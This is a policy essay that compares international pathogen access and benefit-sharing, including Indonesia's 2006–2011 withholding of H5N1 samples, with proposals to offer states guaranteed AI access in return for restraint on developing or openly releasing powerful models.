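# Pathogen access and benefit-sharing as a precedent for trading AI access for restraint

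## How pathogen sharing became a trade

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is a rule of international law about biological material. A country gives access to a plant, animal or microbe from its territory on agreed terms, and whoever uses the material shares the benefits with that country. Governments wrote the rule into a biodiversity treaty in 1992. They have since applied it to the viruses and bacteria that cause epidemics, so that a country that finds and shares a dangerous new strain can expect money, vaccines or other help in return.

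Under some similar proposals in AI governance, a state that held back from building or releasing dangerous AI models would get guaranteed access to advanced AI. A pathogen deal rewards a country for handing over a sample or a file, while an AI deal of this kind would reward restraint, which has to continue for as long as the danger does. Even so, pathogen sharing offers decades of experience with promises of this sort.

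### What vaccine makers need, and who has it

Work on countermeasures (vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests) starts with the pathogen. In *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security* (2021), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, Gian Luca Burci and Frederic Perron-Welch explain that researchers need samples and related data to identify a pathogen and to develop tests and treatments, and that health authorities cannot assess the risk without rapid sharing. With a physical sample, a laboratory can grow the virus, study the disease it causes in animals, and check whether existing vaccines and tests still work against it.

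Sequence data is the pathogen's genetic code, stored as a digital file. (Negotiators under the biodiversity treaties call it digital sequence information, or DSI, as a placeholder term.) For some purposes the file can replace the sample. An mRNA vaccine designer needs the code for the viral protein the vaccine will make the body produce, and a laboratory with the right equipment can use a sequence to rebuild part or all of a pathogen. Chinese scientists uploaded the first sequence of SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, to the public database GenBank on 5 January 2020, according to ASIL, and vaccine developers elsewhere could start from that file.

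Early access to a pathogen matters because no later step can begin without it. Even for ordinary influenza, manufacturers need recent strains for each season's vaccine because the virus keeps changing. The World Health Organization (WHO) has voiced concern about delays in obtaining them.

At the start of an outbreak, the samples are in hospitals and public laboratories near the first patients. Many epidemics begin in low- and middle-income countries, where people often live close to livestock and wild animals. Most of the companies that can turn a sample into a vaccine are in a smaller group of mostly richer countries. In access and benefit-sharing (ABS), the country that supplies a pathogen or its sequence is the *provider*, and the laboratory or company that works with it is the *user*. These roles can change, since a country with a strong vaccine industry becomes a provider when a new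 virus appears there.

Scientists soon upload sequence data to international databases, often because a journal or funder requires it. The provider then controls the data only as far as the database's terms allow. Some databases let anyone download anonymously, while others ask users to register and accept conditions.

Providers and users may have reasons not to deal with each other. The legal scholar Strobeyko gives two examples in *When science meets sovereignty* (2026). A state may be reluctant to share a virus if it won't be able to afford the resulting vaccine, and a firm may look for comparable material in a country that imposes fewer conditions. Common rules are supposed to make sharing worthwhile for states and make it harder for firms to avoid the conditions.

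### From free collection to national permission

For most of the twentieth century, researchers from richer countries could often collect specimens abroad, along with local knowledge about how to use them, without asking the government or paying anyone. Strobeyko quotes the scholars Oldham and Thambisetty, who describe a "colonial era trope" in which developing countries supply raw materials and eventually receive expensive manufactured products in return.

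The legal answer came from decolonisation. Newly independent states claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, the sole right to decide who extracted their oil or minerals and on what terms. Strobeyko reads today's claims over genetic material as a continuation of that movement.

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty of 1992, made the claim general. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*, national governments have the authority to determine access, and the exchange has three parts:

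- The user first obtains *prior informed consent*, which is permission from the providing state before access begins. A state can waive this requirement.
- Provider and user then settle *mutually agreed terms*, in practice a contract.
- Treaty parties must take measures to share research results, and the benefits of commercial and other use, fairly with the providing state.

The article also requires providers to try both to make access easier for environmentally sound uses and to avoid restrictions that run counter to the convention's objectives. So governments had the right to set conditions but were normally expected to grant access, although the treaty's verb, "endeavour", makes this a weak duty.

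The convention was not obviously about disease. Its preamble, as reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA, calls the conservation of biological diversity a "common concern of humankind". Pathogens came under the convention because its definition covers genetic material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity and has actual or potential value. A virus carries genes, and it has value to anyone who wants to make a vaccine from it. ASIL is a little more cautious, saying that pathogens "ostensibly" fall within the definition and that the later rules on benefit-sharing contain no specific arrangements for sharing them.

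The convention's wording became politically important when Indonesia, from 2006, invoked it and declined to share samples of H5N1 bird flu. Governments have since written the same principle into health law. In the resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement (WHO 2025), member states reaffirmed their sovereign rights over their biological resources, and the agreement's article on pathogen sharing starts from the same premise.

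A serious objection to all this is that several states can claim to be the provider of the same virus, since it turns up in every country it reaches, unlike a rare plant that may grow in only one valley. Strobeyko points out that sovereign claims can conflict and can ignore any common interest, which is a problem when the threat crosses borders. The alternative in the legal literature is a *research commons*, a shared pool of material and data whose users and contributors set the rules together. Reading a gene sequence doesn't use it up, so the danger for a pathogen commons is not overuse, as it is for a shared pasture, but that states or patent holders restrict access to parts of it.

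Critics of the commons reply that openness is never politically neutral, and that appeals to scientific freedom can hide existing control and inequality. Their reply seems especially strong for pathogens. Open access to a virus solves just half the problem if only some can buy the vaccine. ABS at least puts access to both into the same negotiation, though other critics doubt that a market-style exchange will produce a fair distribution.

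### What counts as a benefit

*Monetary* benefits include access fees, payments when a product reaches a development milestone, and royalties on sales. *Non-monetary* benefits include joint research, training, access to technology, and goods such as vaccine doses.

That second category includes both co-authored papers and vaccine shipments, which differ greatly in value to a health ministry during an outbreak. According to Strobeyko, states with large research and manufacturing capacity have tended to stress open information, scientific recognition and collaboration in the recent negotiations. Many low- and middle-income countries have asked for enforceable commitments that include money and goods.

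The pathogen trade is also unusual within ABS because countries want countermeasures in return. A country that licenses a plant extract can wait years for its royalties, but one that shares a pandemic virus wants doses within months, when every other country wants them too.

### The three regimes

**The Nagoya Protocol** (2010) is a treaty that supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) with more detail on how users obtain consent, agree terms and share benefits, usually through a separate negotiation with each provider country. It has been in force since 12 October 2014, and the CBD's page *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* lists 143 parties, including Armenia since September 2026.

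The **Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework**, adopted in 2011, covers influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Laboratories share these viruses through a network that WHO coordinates, and manufacturers that receive samples promise benefits in return. The framework is in operation, but it does not itself legally bind states because it is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. Its binding obligations come from the contracts that recipients sign.

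The World Health Assembly adopted the **WHO Pandemic Agreement** on 20 May 2025. The agreement would extend the bargain to pathogens with pandemic potential more generally, through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. It is not in force, because states cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex with the system's rules. The annex was still unfinished after talks in November 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target.

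Under the agreement's final articles, WHO members would still have to open the text for signature once the annex was finished, and the agreement would take effect thirty days after the sixtieth ratification or equivalent step.

All three regimes rely on contracts to deliver benefits, because companies make most of the vaccines and a treaty between states does not by itself oblige a company to supply them. Under the CBD and Nagoya, the contract is between the provider and the user. Under the PIP Framework, it is between WHO and the recipient of the virus, and the benefits go to countries according to need, whether or not they supplied the sample. The PABS system would also use contracts with WHO. Its "participating manufacturers" would have to supply part of their pandemic production, but the annex has not yet defined which companies these are.

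### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers, set by its developer through training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download a model with *open weights* and run it on suitable hardware. A *closed model* stays on computers that its developer controls or authorises, and users reach it through a service such as a website or a paid connection for software. In an access-for-restraint deal, a state or firm would refrain from developing certain models, or from releasing their weights, in return for access to advanced AI. A *holdout* is a state or firm that can release powerful weights and has not agreed to refrain.

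A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them, because deleting the original file leaves every copy working. People can run a copy on their own machines without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch the model off, see how they use it, or force them to install a correction after someone discovers a dangerous ability. They can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it requires someone to find the user and bring a case. Newer models may make an old one less attractive, but it keeps all its abilities. The developer of a closed model can change the service, block an account or shut the model down, at least as long as nobody steals the weights. Sequence data has much the same problem as open weights because, as Strobeyko notes, users can easily download, reproduce and modify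 it.

Holdouts are more damaging to an AI deal than to a pathogen-sharing system. Laboratories still receive influenza samples from other countries when a few refuse to share. But if one holdout releases a sufficiently dangerous AI model, everyone else's restraint may achieve very little.

The two trades also differ in when each side meets its obligations. A provider that has handed over a virus has little left to withhold, so it bears the risk that the vaccines never come. A state that refrains from releasing a model can still release it later, and the supplier of AI services can still cut the state off. In the meantime, the state would hold an *access guarantee*, a promise about which AI services it gets, how soon, at what price and for how long.

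| | Pathogen sharing | Access-for-restraint deal on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | Samples and sequence data | The ability to develop powerful models or release their weights |
| Who holds it | The provider country | States and firms with that ability |
| Who wants it, and how | Laboratories and manufacturers, which want to use it | States and developers worried about dangerous models, which want it left unused |
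| What the holder gets in return | Money, countermeasures, research cooperation | Guaranteed access to advanced AI |
| Who must deliver | Users of the pathogen, above all manufacturers, under contract | Developers of closed models, and governments that can permit or block their services |

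## What the AI proposals offer in return for restraint

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI are mainly about who trains the most capable models and under what rules, or how poorer countries can get a share of the gains, rather than about open weights. Several describe deals that offer access in return for restraint, but the restraint is usually on developing models, and the release of finished models gets much less attention.

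### Reasons to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, identifies three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. The first is economic development. Left to the market, the gains from AI may go mostly to rich countries and owners of capital, while automation erodes the advantage that many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work. The second is technological self-determination. A country that depends on foreign AI has little influence over how it works, and may want the means to build its own. The third is geopolitical. Leading states can use AI benefits to win diplomatic support, sell more products abroad, or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

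Access-for-restraint deals belong under the geopolitical motive. All states may be better off if everyone follows common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore them, or to stay out of an agreement that might hold back its own AI industry. If only participants get the benefits, states give up more by staying out.

Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that a state that is behind in AI, and trusts the leaders to share their gains, may do better by cutting its own investment than by entering a race it will probably lose. But they warn that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which can tempt a follower to race when it would otherwise have stayed out. Pathogen deals don't have this problem to the same degree, because a vaccine dose doesn't help its recipient make a more dangerous virus, while shared chips could help a state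 train the model that the deal was supposed to prevent.

### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits by the stage of production they come from:

- *Development resources* are what a developer needs to build a model: computing power (often called *compute*), data, skilled people, and knowledge of training methods.
- *Access to systems* covers finished applications, connections through which other software can use a model (APIs), and models with open weights. Governments could subsidise access, and companies could charge less in poorer countries.
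- *Financial proceeds* are a share of company profits or of the tax on them. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold.

Whether the provider can withdraw the benefit matters greatly in a restraint deal. A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing time. The survey puts APIs and open models in the same category because both let people use a system. However, a developer can close an API account but cannot recall an open model.

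The survey also treats open models as a benefit to share. They cost nothing to download, local developers can adapt them, and the Indian government has made building on them a core part of its IndiaAI programme. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could, at least at first, offer the most advanced systems only through controlled access, but they present this as a safety measure, not as a concession made in exchange for something. Under a deal that stopped open release, countries like India would lose a benefit before they received anything.

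*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) breaks access down further, from the US government's point of view. The US could share a narrow model built for healthcare instead of a general one, or a general model one to three generations behind the best. It could filter the answers, monitor use, limit the speed, and keep the power to cut the service off. Justen also lists benefits well beyond AI services, including money, energy, military protection, defences against biological weapons, and "seats at the table" where officials decide how to develop and use advanced models.

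### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Justen calls some of these offers *power-sharing* because they would change how strong the recipient is relative to the provider, whereas *benefit-sharing* would leave that balance roughly the same. Monitored access to an American model would be benefit-sharing, but unmonitored access to the best American models, or a real vote on how they are used, would be power-sharing. The line is blurry, since even money starts to look like power if the sums are very large and the provider can't take them back.

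According to Justen, a state that gives up something as significant as its own advanced AI programme may want power in return. Suppose the US promised China benefits if it stopped developing extremely advanced AI. China would give up its own development, while the US kept complete control of the technology and could later break its promise, leaving China with little in return. Larger benefits wouldn't solve this, because the US could withdraw those too. China might insist on something the US couldn't take back, or on a share of control over the models themselves.

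Providers have good reason to want benefits that recipients lose if they leave the agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient leave with the chips and model weights it had received, and so calls for benefits that are valuable to the recipient but hard to keep after leaving. One benefit seems unlikely to satisfy both sides, because a recipient that can't keep the benefit after leaving could also lose it if the provider breaks the agreement.

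Justen suggests some partial remedies. The parties could move in small, reversible steps, so that China would halt its programme without dismantling it and could restart if the US cheated. Each side could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the deal. The US could first build a record of keeping smaller promises. But Justen doubts that these methods would work indefinitely. If advanced AI made one state so strong that it could break almost any promise with few consequences, others might foresee this and refuse to make a deal.

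This argument for power-sharing seems weaker when a state gives up only the release of weights. A state that stops development falls further behind every month and can't recover the lost time by restarting. A state that keeps a finished model closed can still use and improve it, and can publish the weights if the other side cheats. Access to services might then be enough, at least for states that don't see open release as central to their strategy.

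### Who would promise what to whom

O'Keefe's proposal, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, is the most complete bargain of the group. The US and its democratic allies would form the core, and most other states could join if they accepted all the commitments. Each member would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, under common standards meant to prevent catastrophes. Members that stood to gain most from frontier AI would pay for programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would cooperate to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, mainly through security requirements and export controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights.

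The commitments depend on one another. Benefit-sharing compensates members for the burden of regulation, and controls on non-members stop them from undercutting members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The benefits might include subsidised use of models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe thinks the recipient states should lead in choosing among them.

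The scheme depends on the allies' control of the chip supply chain. They contributed more than 90 per cent of its value when O'Keefe wrote. O'Keefe concedes that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry, unless China joined. The proposal also works best where private companies do most of the development, because governments may find it harder to restrain their own projects than to regulate a firm.

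*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would need domestic rules that met international minimum standards, and its own regulators would deal with local firms. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

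The scheme could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Each certified state would then already have the punishment for breaking the agreement in its own law, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid applying it, rather than to impose it as they normally do. The main incentive to join is continued trade, but the proposal also includes some more generous benefit-sharing, since the organisation or a separate body would help spread safe AI technology. The organisation could also monitor firms for states that lack the capacity, which would make joining cheaper for them.

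Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a related scheme in which the main reward would be access to chips. Only states with a certified system of frontier regulation could import advanced chips. An international agency would monitor the rules and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. Belfield assumes that frontier models will still need enormous computing power, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made the largest data centres unnecessary.

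A state that can already buy chips gains nothing new under these trade-based schemes and only avoids a loss. By contrast, a promise of vaccines offers something new to a country that would otherwise have none. Dennis and colleagues describe how a trade-based offer could become coercive if a leading state restricts a technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. A state already under export controls might still see chip access as a gain. For other states, these proposals look more like a threat of exclusion combined with a benefit programme.

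### Restraint on training and restraint on release

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such agreements published since 2023. Most would regulate models whose training uses more than a set number of computing operations. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ operations in a treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil to 10²⁵ in a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add another, above which all training would be banned.

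Training compute is attractive as a measure because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and because inspectors can detect and count large collections of chips. A limit on training also prevents the release of models above the threshold, since they are never trained. But a developer could still train a model just below the threshold and publish its weights freely. The reviewed proposals would revise their thresholds as better algorithms made it possible to train equally capable models with less compute. A revision could prevent the next such model from being trained, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

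Many of the reviewed proposals also use safety tests to decide whether a developer may continue work on a model or deploy it, which comes closer to a rule on open weights. Belfield would eventually have regulators approve the deployment of potentially high-risk models, and a regulator with that power could presumably permit a closed service while refusing an open release. O'Keefe proposes export controls on non-members and does not discuss open release by name, but a coalition that published high-risk weights would defeat those controls, because non-members could obtain the weights as easily as members.

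| Proposal | Restraint | What participants would get | Place of open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Frontier development and deployment only under common safety rules; no spread of high-risk systems to non-members | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash, plus access to allied chips | Not named, but export controls could cover high-risk weights |
| Trager and colleagues | Domestic regulation that meets international minimum standards | Trade in AI products and possibly chips, with some technology-sharing | Mentioned as one way in which risks cross borders |
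| Belfield | Frontier training only under certified oversight | Advanced chips | Possible through regulators' approval of deployment |
| Justen | A halt to certain high-risk development, or steps against the spread of weaponised AI | Money, monitored model access, security help or a share of control | Main examples concern development and the spread of dangerous systems |
| Dennis and colleagues | Varies; participation in safety agreements is one possibility | Development resources, access to systems or financial proceeds | Open models are a benefit to share |

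### Five objections to benefit-sharing

Dennis and colleagues raise five difficulties that apply whichever benefit is offered. One is that benefit-sharing may be redundant, because markets could spread AI without it. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and prices for closed models have fallen. But access still isn't cheap everywhere. Around the start of 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API cost about $18, roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

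A restraint deal would fail if it offered a service that states could already get, because they would have no reason to give anything up for it. Much of the free access now available comes from open models. An agreement to stop releasing them would make its own access guarantee more valuable, but only by removing something that people had before. Governments in countries that rely on open models could reasonably object to having to accept restraint in exchange for a replacement.

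The scheme may also be too hard to carry out, because governments would have to spend money abroad and companies would have to accept lower profits, often against their own interests. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Potential recipients know this, and no court can readily force a state to keep an international promise. Even if states keep their promises, the benefits may be small where people lack the infrastructure to use what they are given, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

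Sharing could also increase risk, either by giving capable systems to people who misuse them or by adding competitors who cut corners on safety. Dennis and colleagues recommend safeguards such as audits, monitored computing, and access through APIs that limit how far users can modify a model.

Geopolitics may also restrict sharing. Leading states already limit exports of advanced chips, and they will probably be least willing to share AI when it is most strategically important. A promise made before a technology becomes strategically important could therefore become harder to keep just when the recipient needs it.

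The remaining objection is coercion. A country that builds its economy and public services around a foreign model becomes vulnerable to whoever can switch it off, and the provider could threaten to do so unless the country changed some unrelated policy. This concern is hard to reconcile with the advice on safety, because the monitoring and revocable access that make sharing less risky for the provider would also let it apply pressure. An access guarantee would have to include conditions for cutting off service, and preferably give that decision to someone other than the provider.

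### Official offers and policy advice

Governments have offered help with AI for some years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names shared benefits as a basic principle. Dennis and colleagues report that it includes support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and access to AI products and services. That year, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners also committed £80 million to AI-driven development in Africa. In 2024, the US launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which pledged $100 million for training and wider access.

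Dennis and colleagues describe these as development programmes and report no requirement that recipients refrain from building or releasing models. They think the help could make recipients more likely to side with the donor on AI governance. However, a government can accept the help and still publish any model weights it likes.

Some advice to the US government comes closer to a trade, though it comes from outside government and is not an official offer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", as part of a replacement for the Biden administration's rule on AI exports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to support access to useful AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power, but mentioned no promise in return. If foreign services were good enough, some governments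 might decide that building their own wasn't worth the cost, but they could later change their minds. CNAS did want data centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to include safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the US lead in computing power for AI.

Dennis and colleagues suggested two forums where governments could discuss more ambitious schemes. One was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was still being planned when they wrote. They thought it could give poorer countries a proper voice but might move too slowly. The other was the series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The summits had brought China into safety discussions and obtained commitments from major developers, but would need many more participants from low- and middle-income countries.

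### A direct comparison with pathogen sharing

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the comparison with pathogens explicitly but briefly. They argue that poorer countries have usually failed to get a fair return when researchers in richer countries use their genetic resources, and give pandemic-related products as an example. They expect AI benefit-sharing to reinforce existing inequalities in a similar way, especially if the US and China use it to compete for allies.

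Wiaterek and Snoeij's comparison is about fairness, and they don't consider a state that gets AI access in return for restraint or examine how particular pathogen agreements have worked. But their explanation for the poor returns, that the countries meant to benefit have too little influence over the terms, applies to both trades. They therefore want researchers to work out what bargaining power these countries have, and suggest starting with India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote and might be able to demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop its own.

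## What a country can withhold, and what that is worth

Countries have bargaining power in the pathogen trade because they can refuse to share samples. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples, which richer countries badly wanted, abroad, hoping for a better deal on vaccines.

### Indonesia and the H5N1 samples

For about half a century, countries had shared influenza viruses through a WHO-coordinated network, then called the Global Influenza Surveillance Network. They sent samples to WHO collaborating centres in the UK, the US, Japan and Australia. The centres analysed the viruses, WHO picked out the most worrying strains, and manufacturers made vaccines from them. Companies typically produced 250 to 300 million doses of influenza vaccine a year (Garrett and Fidler 2007, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*), and most went to people in developed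 countries.

Indonesia reported its first human case of H5N1 in 2005. By February 2007 the virus had killed 63 of Indonesia's 81 known patients, the most deaths in any country, according to the UN News article *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples*. H5N1 did not pass easily between people, but a few mutations might have changed that, and scientists needed recent samples to watch for them.

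Then Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without telling them or asking for consent, according to Irwin, in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*. WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses, made without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. *History of scrub typhus in Indonesia* also reports unauthorised sharing with drug companies and a database at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, dates Indonesia's refusal to the end of 2006, while Irwin dates it to January 2007.

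Indonesia mainly wanted access to vaccines. In March 2007 one of its officials complained to Intellectual Property Watch of an "unfair mechanism" that let manufacturers use a country's virus without any guarantee that the country would get the vaccine (*Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System*, 2007). The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, later accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties or other payments. An adviser to Health Minister Siti Fadilah Supari replied in the Taipei Times (2008) that Indonesia did not want money for its samples, but a system that would make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, perhaps through a trust that could buy in bulk or arrange lower prices for poorer buyers.

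Indonesia also wanted control over how its samples were used. At talks in November 2007 it insisted on a contract, a standard material transfer agreement, for every sample that left the country. Recipients could use the sample for diagnosis, but would need the country's permission for any commercial use, including vaccine production. A country that could refuse permission could also charge for it, so Leavitt's suspicion had some basis even if money was not the aim.

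### The legal and public health replies

Indonesia's legal case began with the claim that it had sovereignty over samples taken from its territory, so nobody could use them without its consent. Fidler finds this plausible, because the surveillance network operated by scientific custom, without a treaty. The main treaty on the spread of disease was WHO's International Health Regulations. The 1969 version, then still in force, did not cover influenza or require countries to share samples of any disease.

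Indonesia also relied on the consent and benefit-sharing rules of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Fidler thinks these rules fit the case badly because they were meant to protect resources that a country's people had conserved or cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The convention's members had discussed bird flu as a threat to wildlife. These are fair points about the convention's purpose, though its wording is broad enough to include a virus.

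Indonesia's opponents pointed to the revised health regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005 and which took effect in June 2007. These oblige states to give WHO "public health information" about events that might become an international emergency. The US argued that this meant sharing virus samples promptly and "without preconditions", and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, took a similar view. On the other reading, "information" covers facts, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths, but not virus samples. An early draft of the regulations had a clause about deliberate attacks, later dropped, that listed information and samples separately.

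The narrower reading seems stronger on the wording alone. But Fidler suggests that the legal argument may have mattered less than the fact that Indonesia had the samples, because anyone who needed them had to bargain with Indonesia whichever reading was right.

The public health objection was harder to answer, because without samples from the worst-affected country, scientists could not properly track the virus or keep diagnostic tests up to date. Indonesians would also have been among the first at risk if the virus had begun to spread between people. Garrett and Fidler call the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous", but they accept that the existing system offered little protection to most of the world. They proposed stockpiling more than 500 million vaccine doses in Hong Kong, with the G8 and several Asian countries guaranteeing to buy the supplies.

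Some Western governments also worried about the precedent. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* describes their reluctance to give in to "viral blackmail". The article suggests that Supari's campaign was aimed partly at an audience at home, where standing up to powerful foreigners was popular.

### What Indonesia gained

Indonesia got promises within months, but a settlement took years. After talks in Jakarta in March 2007, it agreed to resume sharing, and WHO offered to help expand vaccine production and to revise the rules for its laboratories. Indonesia then sent the network three samples. Indonesia and five other countries got a total of $18 million to build their own vaccine manufacturing. Fidler reports that the money came from the US and Japan.

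In May 2007 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution calling for timely virus sharing and "transparent, fair and equitable" sharing of the benefits. Member states asked WHO's director-general to set up an international vaccine stockpile, work out how to distribute pandemic vaccines at affordable prices, and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. The resolution was not legally binding, and Indonesia thought it too weak. Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali that September but remained reluctant to share more.

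The dispute widened in 2008, when Indonesia banned a US Navy medical unit that had analysed samples in Jakarta for decades. In 2009, according to Irwin, it sent the network no samples, not even of the new H1N1 swine flu. Indonesia had meanwhile agreed to share gene sequences through GISAID, an online database whose users promise to consult whoever supplied the data before publishing or making agreements about patents. Scientists could study these sequences, but sequences alone are a limited guide to how a virus will evolve, so the samples were still worth withholding.

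When Irwin wrote in 2010, negotiators had still not agreed on patents or on the contract for samples. The PIP Framework ended the dispute the following year. Experts had called for better access to influenza vaccines before 2006, with little result, but Indonesia's refusal to share samples forced other countries to negotiate. WHO itself credited "Indonesia's leadership" with drawing attention to the needs of developing countries. Most of those countries also supported Indonesia's stress on sovereignty, transparency and equity, according to *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), an account of the Indonesian position. But reaching an agreement took more than four years, during which the world knew less about a virus that could have caused a pandemic.

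### When withholding works

Refusing to share a pathogen sample puts pressure on others only if they need it, need it soon, and cannot get it elsewhere. A laboratory may not need the sample if it can work from a published sequence. If it can wait, the provider may give in first, and if another country has the same virus, the laboratory can ask there.

A buyer will pay at most the difference between what the sample is worth and what the buyer's next-best option is worth. Suppose a sample is worth 100 units to a manufacturer, and a similar one that another country can send a few weeks later is worth 95. The first country can ask for no more than 5, even if the manufacturer will make a large profit from the vaccine.

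Indonesia was in a strong position because most human cases since January 2006 had occurred there, as had most clusters in which the virus had probably passed between people. Samples from elsewhere were a poor substitute. But the need for Indonesia's samples was less urgent than it would have been in a pandemic, which may be one reason other governments could let the dispute continue for so long.

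Brazil had a much weaker position during the 2016 Zika outbreak. Its access laws delayed the export of samples and data, and researchers began to negotiate terms. Then the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could easily obtain it. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* notes that this made the negotiations redundant.

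### Other sources of the same pathogen

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that works on access to medicines, thinks the Pandemic Agreement's system for sharing pathogens will often have Brazil's problem. In a September 2026 note to negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), its director, James Love, argued that companies will often be able to get pathogen samples and data without the system, and will then have little reason to sign its contracts on supplying vaccines and medicines. COVID-19 spread so quickly that samples were easy to find. Countries that share a pathogen with WHO remain free to share it with anyone else, and many have already agreed to do so.

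The US, which has left WHO, is arranging its own supply of pathogen samples. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) reports that 22 African countries signed health agreements with the US in four months. Some of these come with a separate agreement on sharing specimens, seven of which the campaign group Public Citizen has reviewed. A government that signs one gets health funding for its people but gives the US a way to obtain pathogens without accepting the PABS terms. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, compared the deals to "termites in the wood of the house" in an NPR report republished by KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

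Some governments have resisted. Semafor reported that Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on a $367 million agreement because of concerns about sharing health data, and that a government spokesperson called the arrangement "asymmetrical". But the US doesn't need every country to agree, because once a virus has crossed several borders, one willing supplier may be enough.

Love proposes instead that governments require manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before selling a pandemic product, wherever they got the pathogen. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the non-profit Third World Network, replied that lower-income countries lose their bargaining power unless companies accept terms when they first get the data. She told NPR that if WHO has to pursue a company years later, "they can just say no."

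Developing countries have reason to keep benefits tied to access. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* proposes separating the two, but it also describes access to pathogens and data as the "ONLY leverage" in the model under negotiation. Governments in rich countries would have to enforce the proposed alternative, so poorer countries would again depend on their goodwill.

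Still, Love seems right about viruses that spread fast. A provider may have leverage for a few days or weeks, until the virus turns up in a country with easier terms, but making a vaccine takes longer than that. Leverage lasts longer when a disease stays in one region, as H5N1's human cases largely did, but then fewer manufacturers may be interested. Shashikant's point is strongest for contracts that companies sign before anyone knows where the next virus will appear, because a company can't count on finding another source in time.

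### When sharing brings a penalty

A provider also has to consider how sharing might harm it. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly shared their findings. Other governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Michigan Public (2021) reported that only two of the southern African countries covered by the bans, Botswana and South Africa, had found any cases. The UK, Canada and Germany had also found cases but did not appear to face targeted bans.

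UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected that Africans "should not be penalized for identifying and sharing crucial science" (*Secretary-General's Statement on travel restrictions related to COVID-19*, 2021). The UK had been the first country to ban flights. It lifted the ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant variant there, according to the article *Omicron*. The bans particularly harmed tourism. *The End of the Beginning?* adds that patients in southern Africa were often the last to get the vaccines that manufacturers had adapted to Omicron with the help of data from the region.

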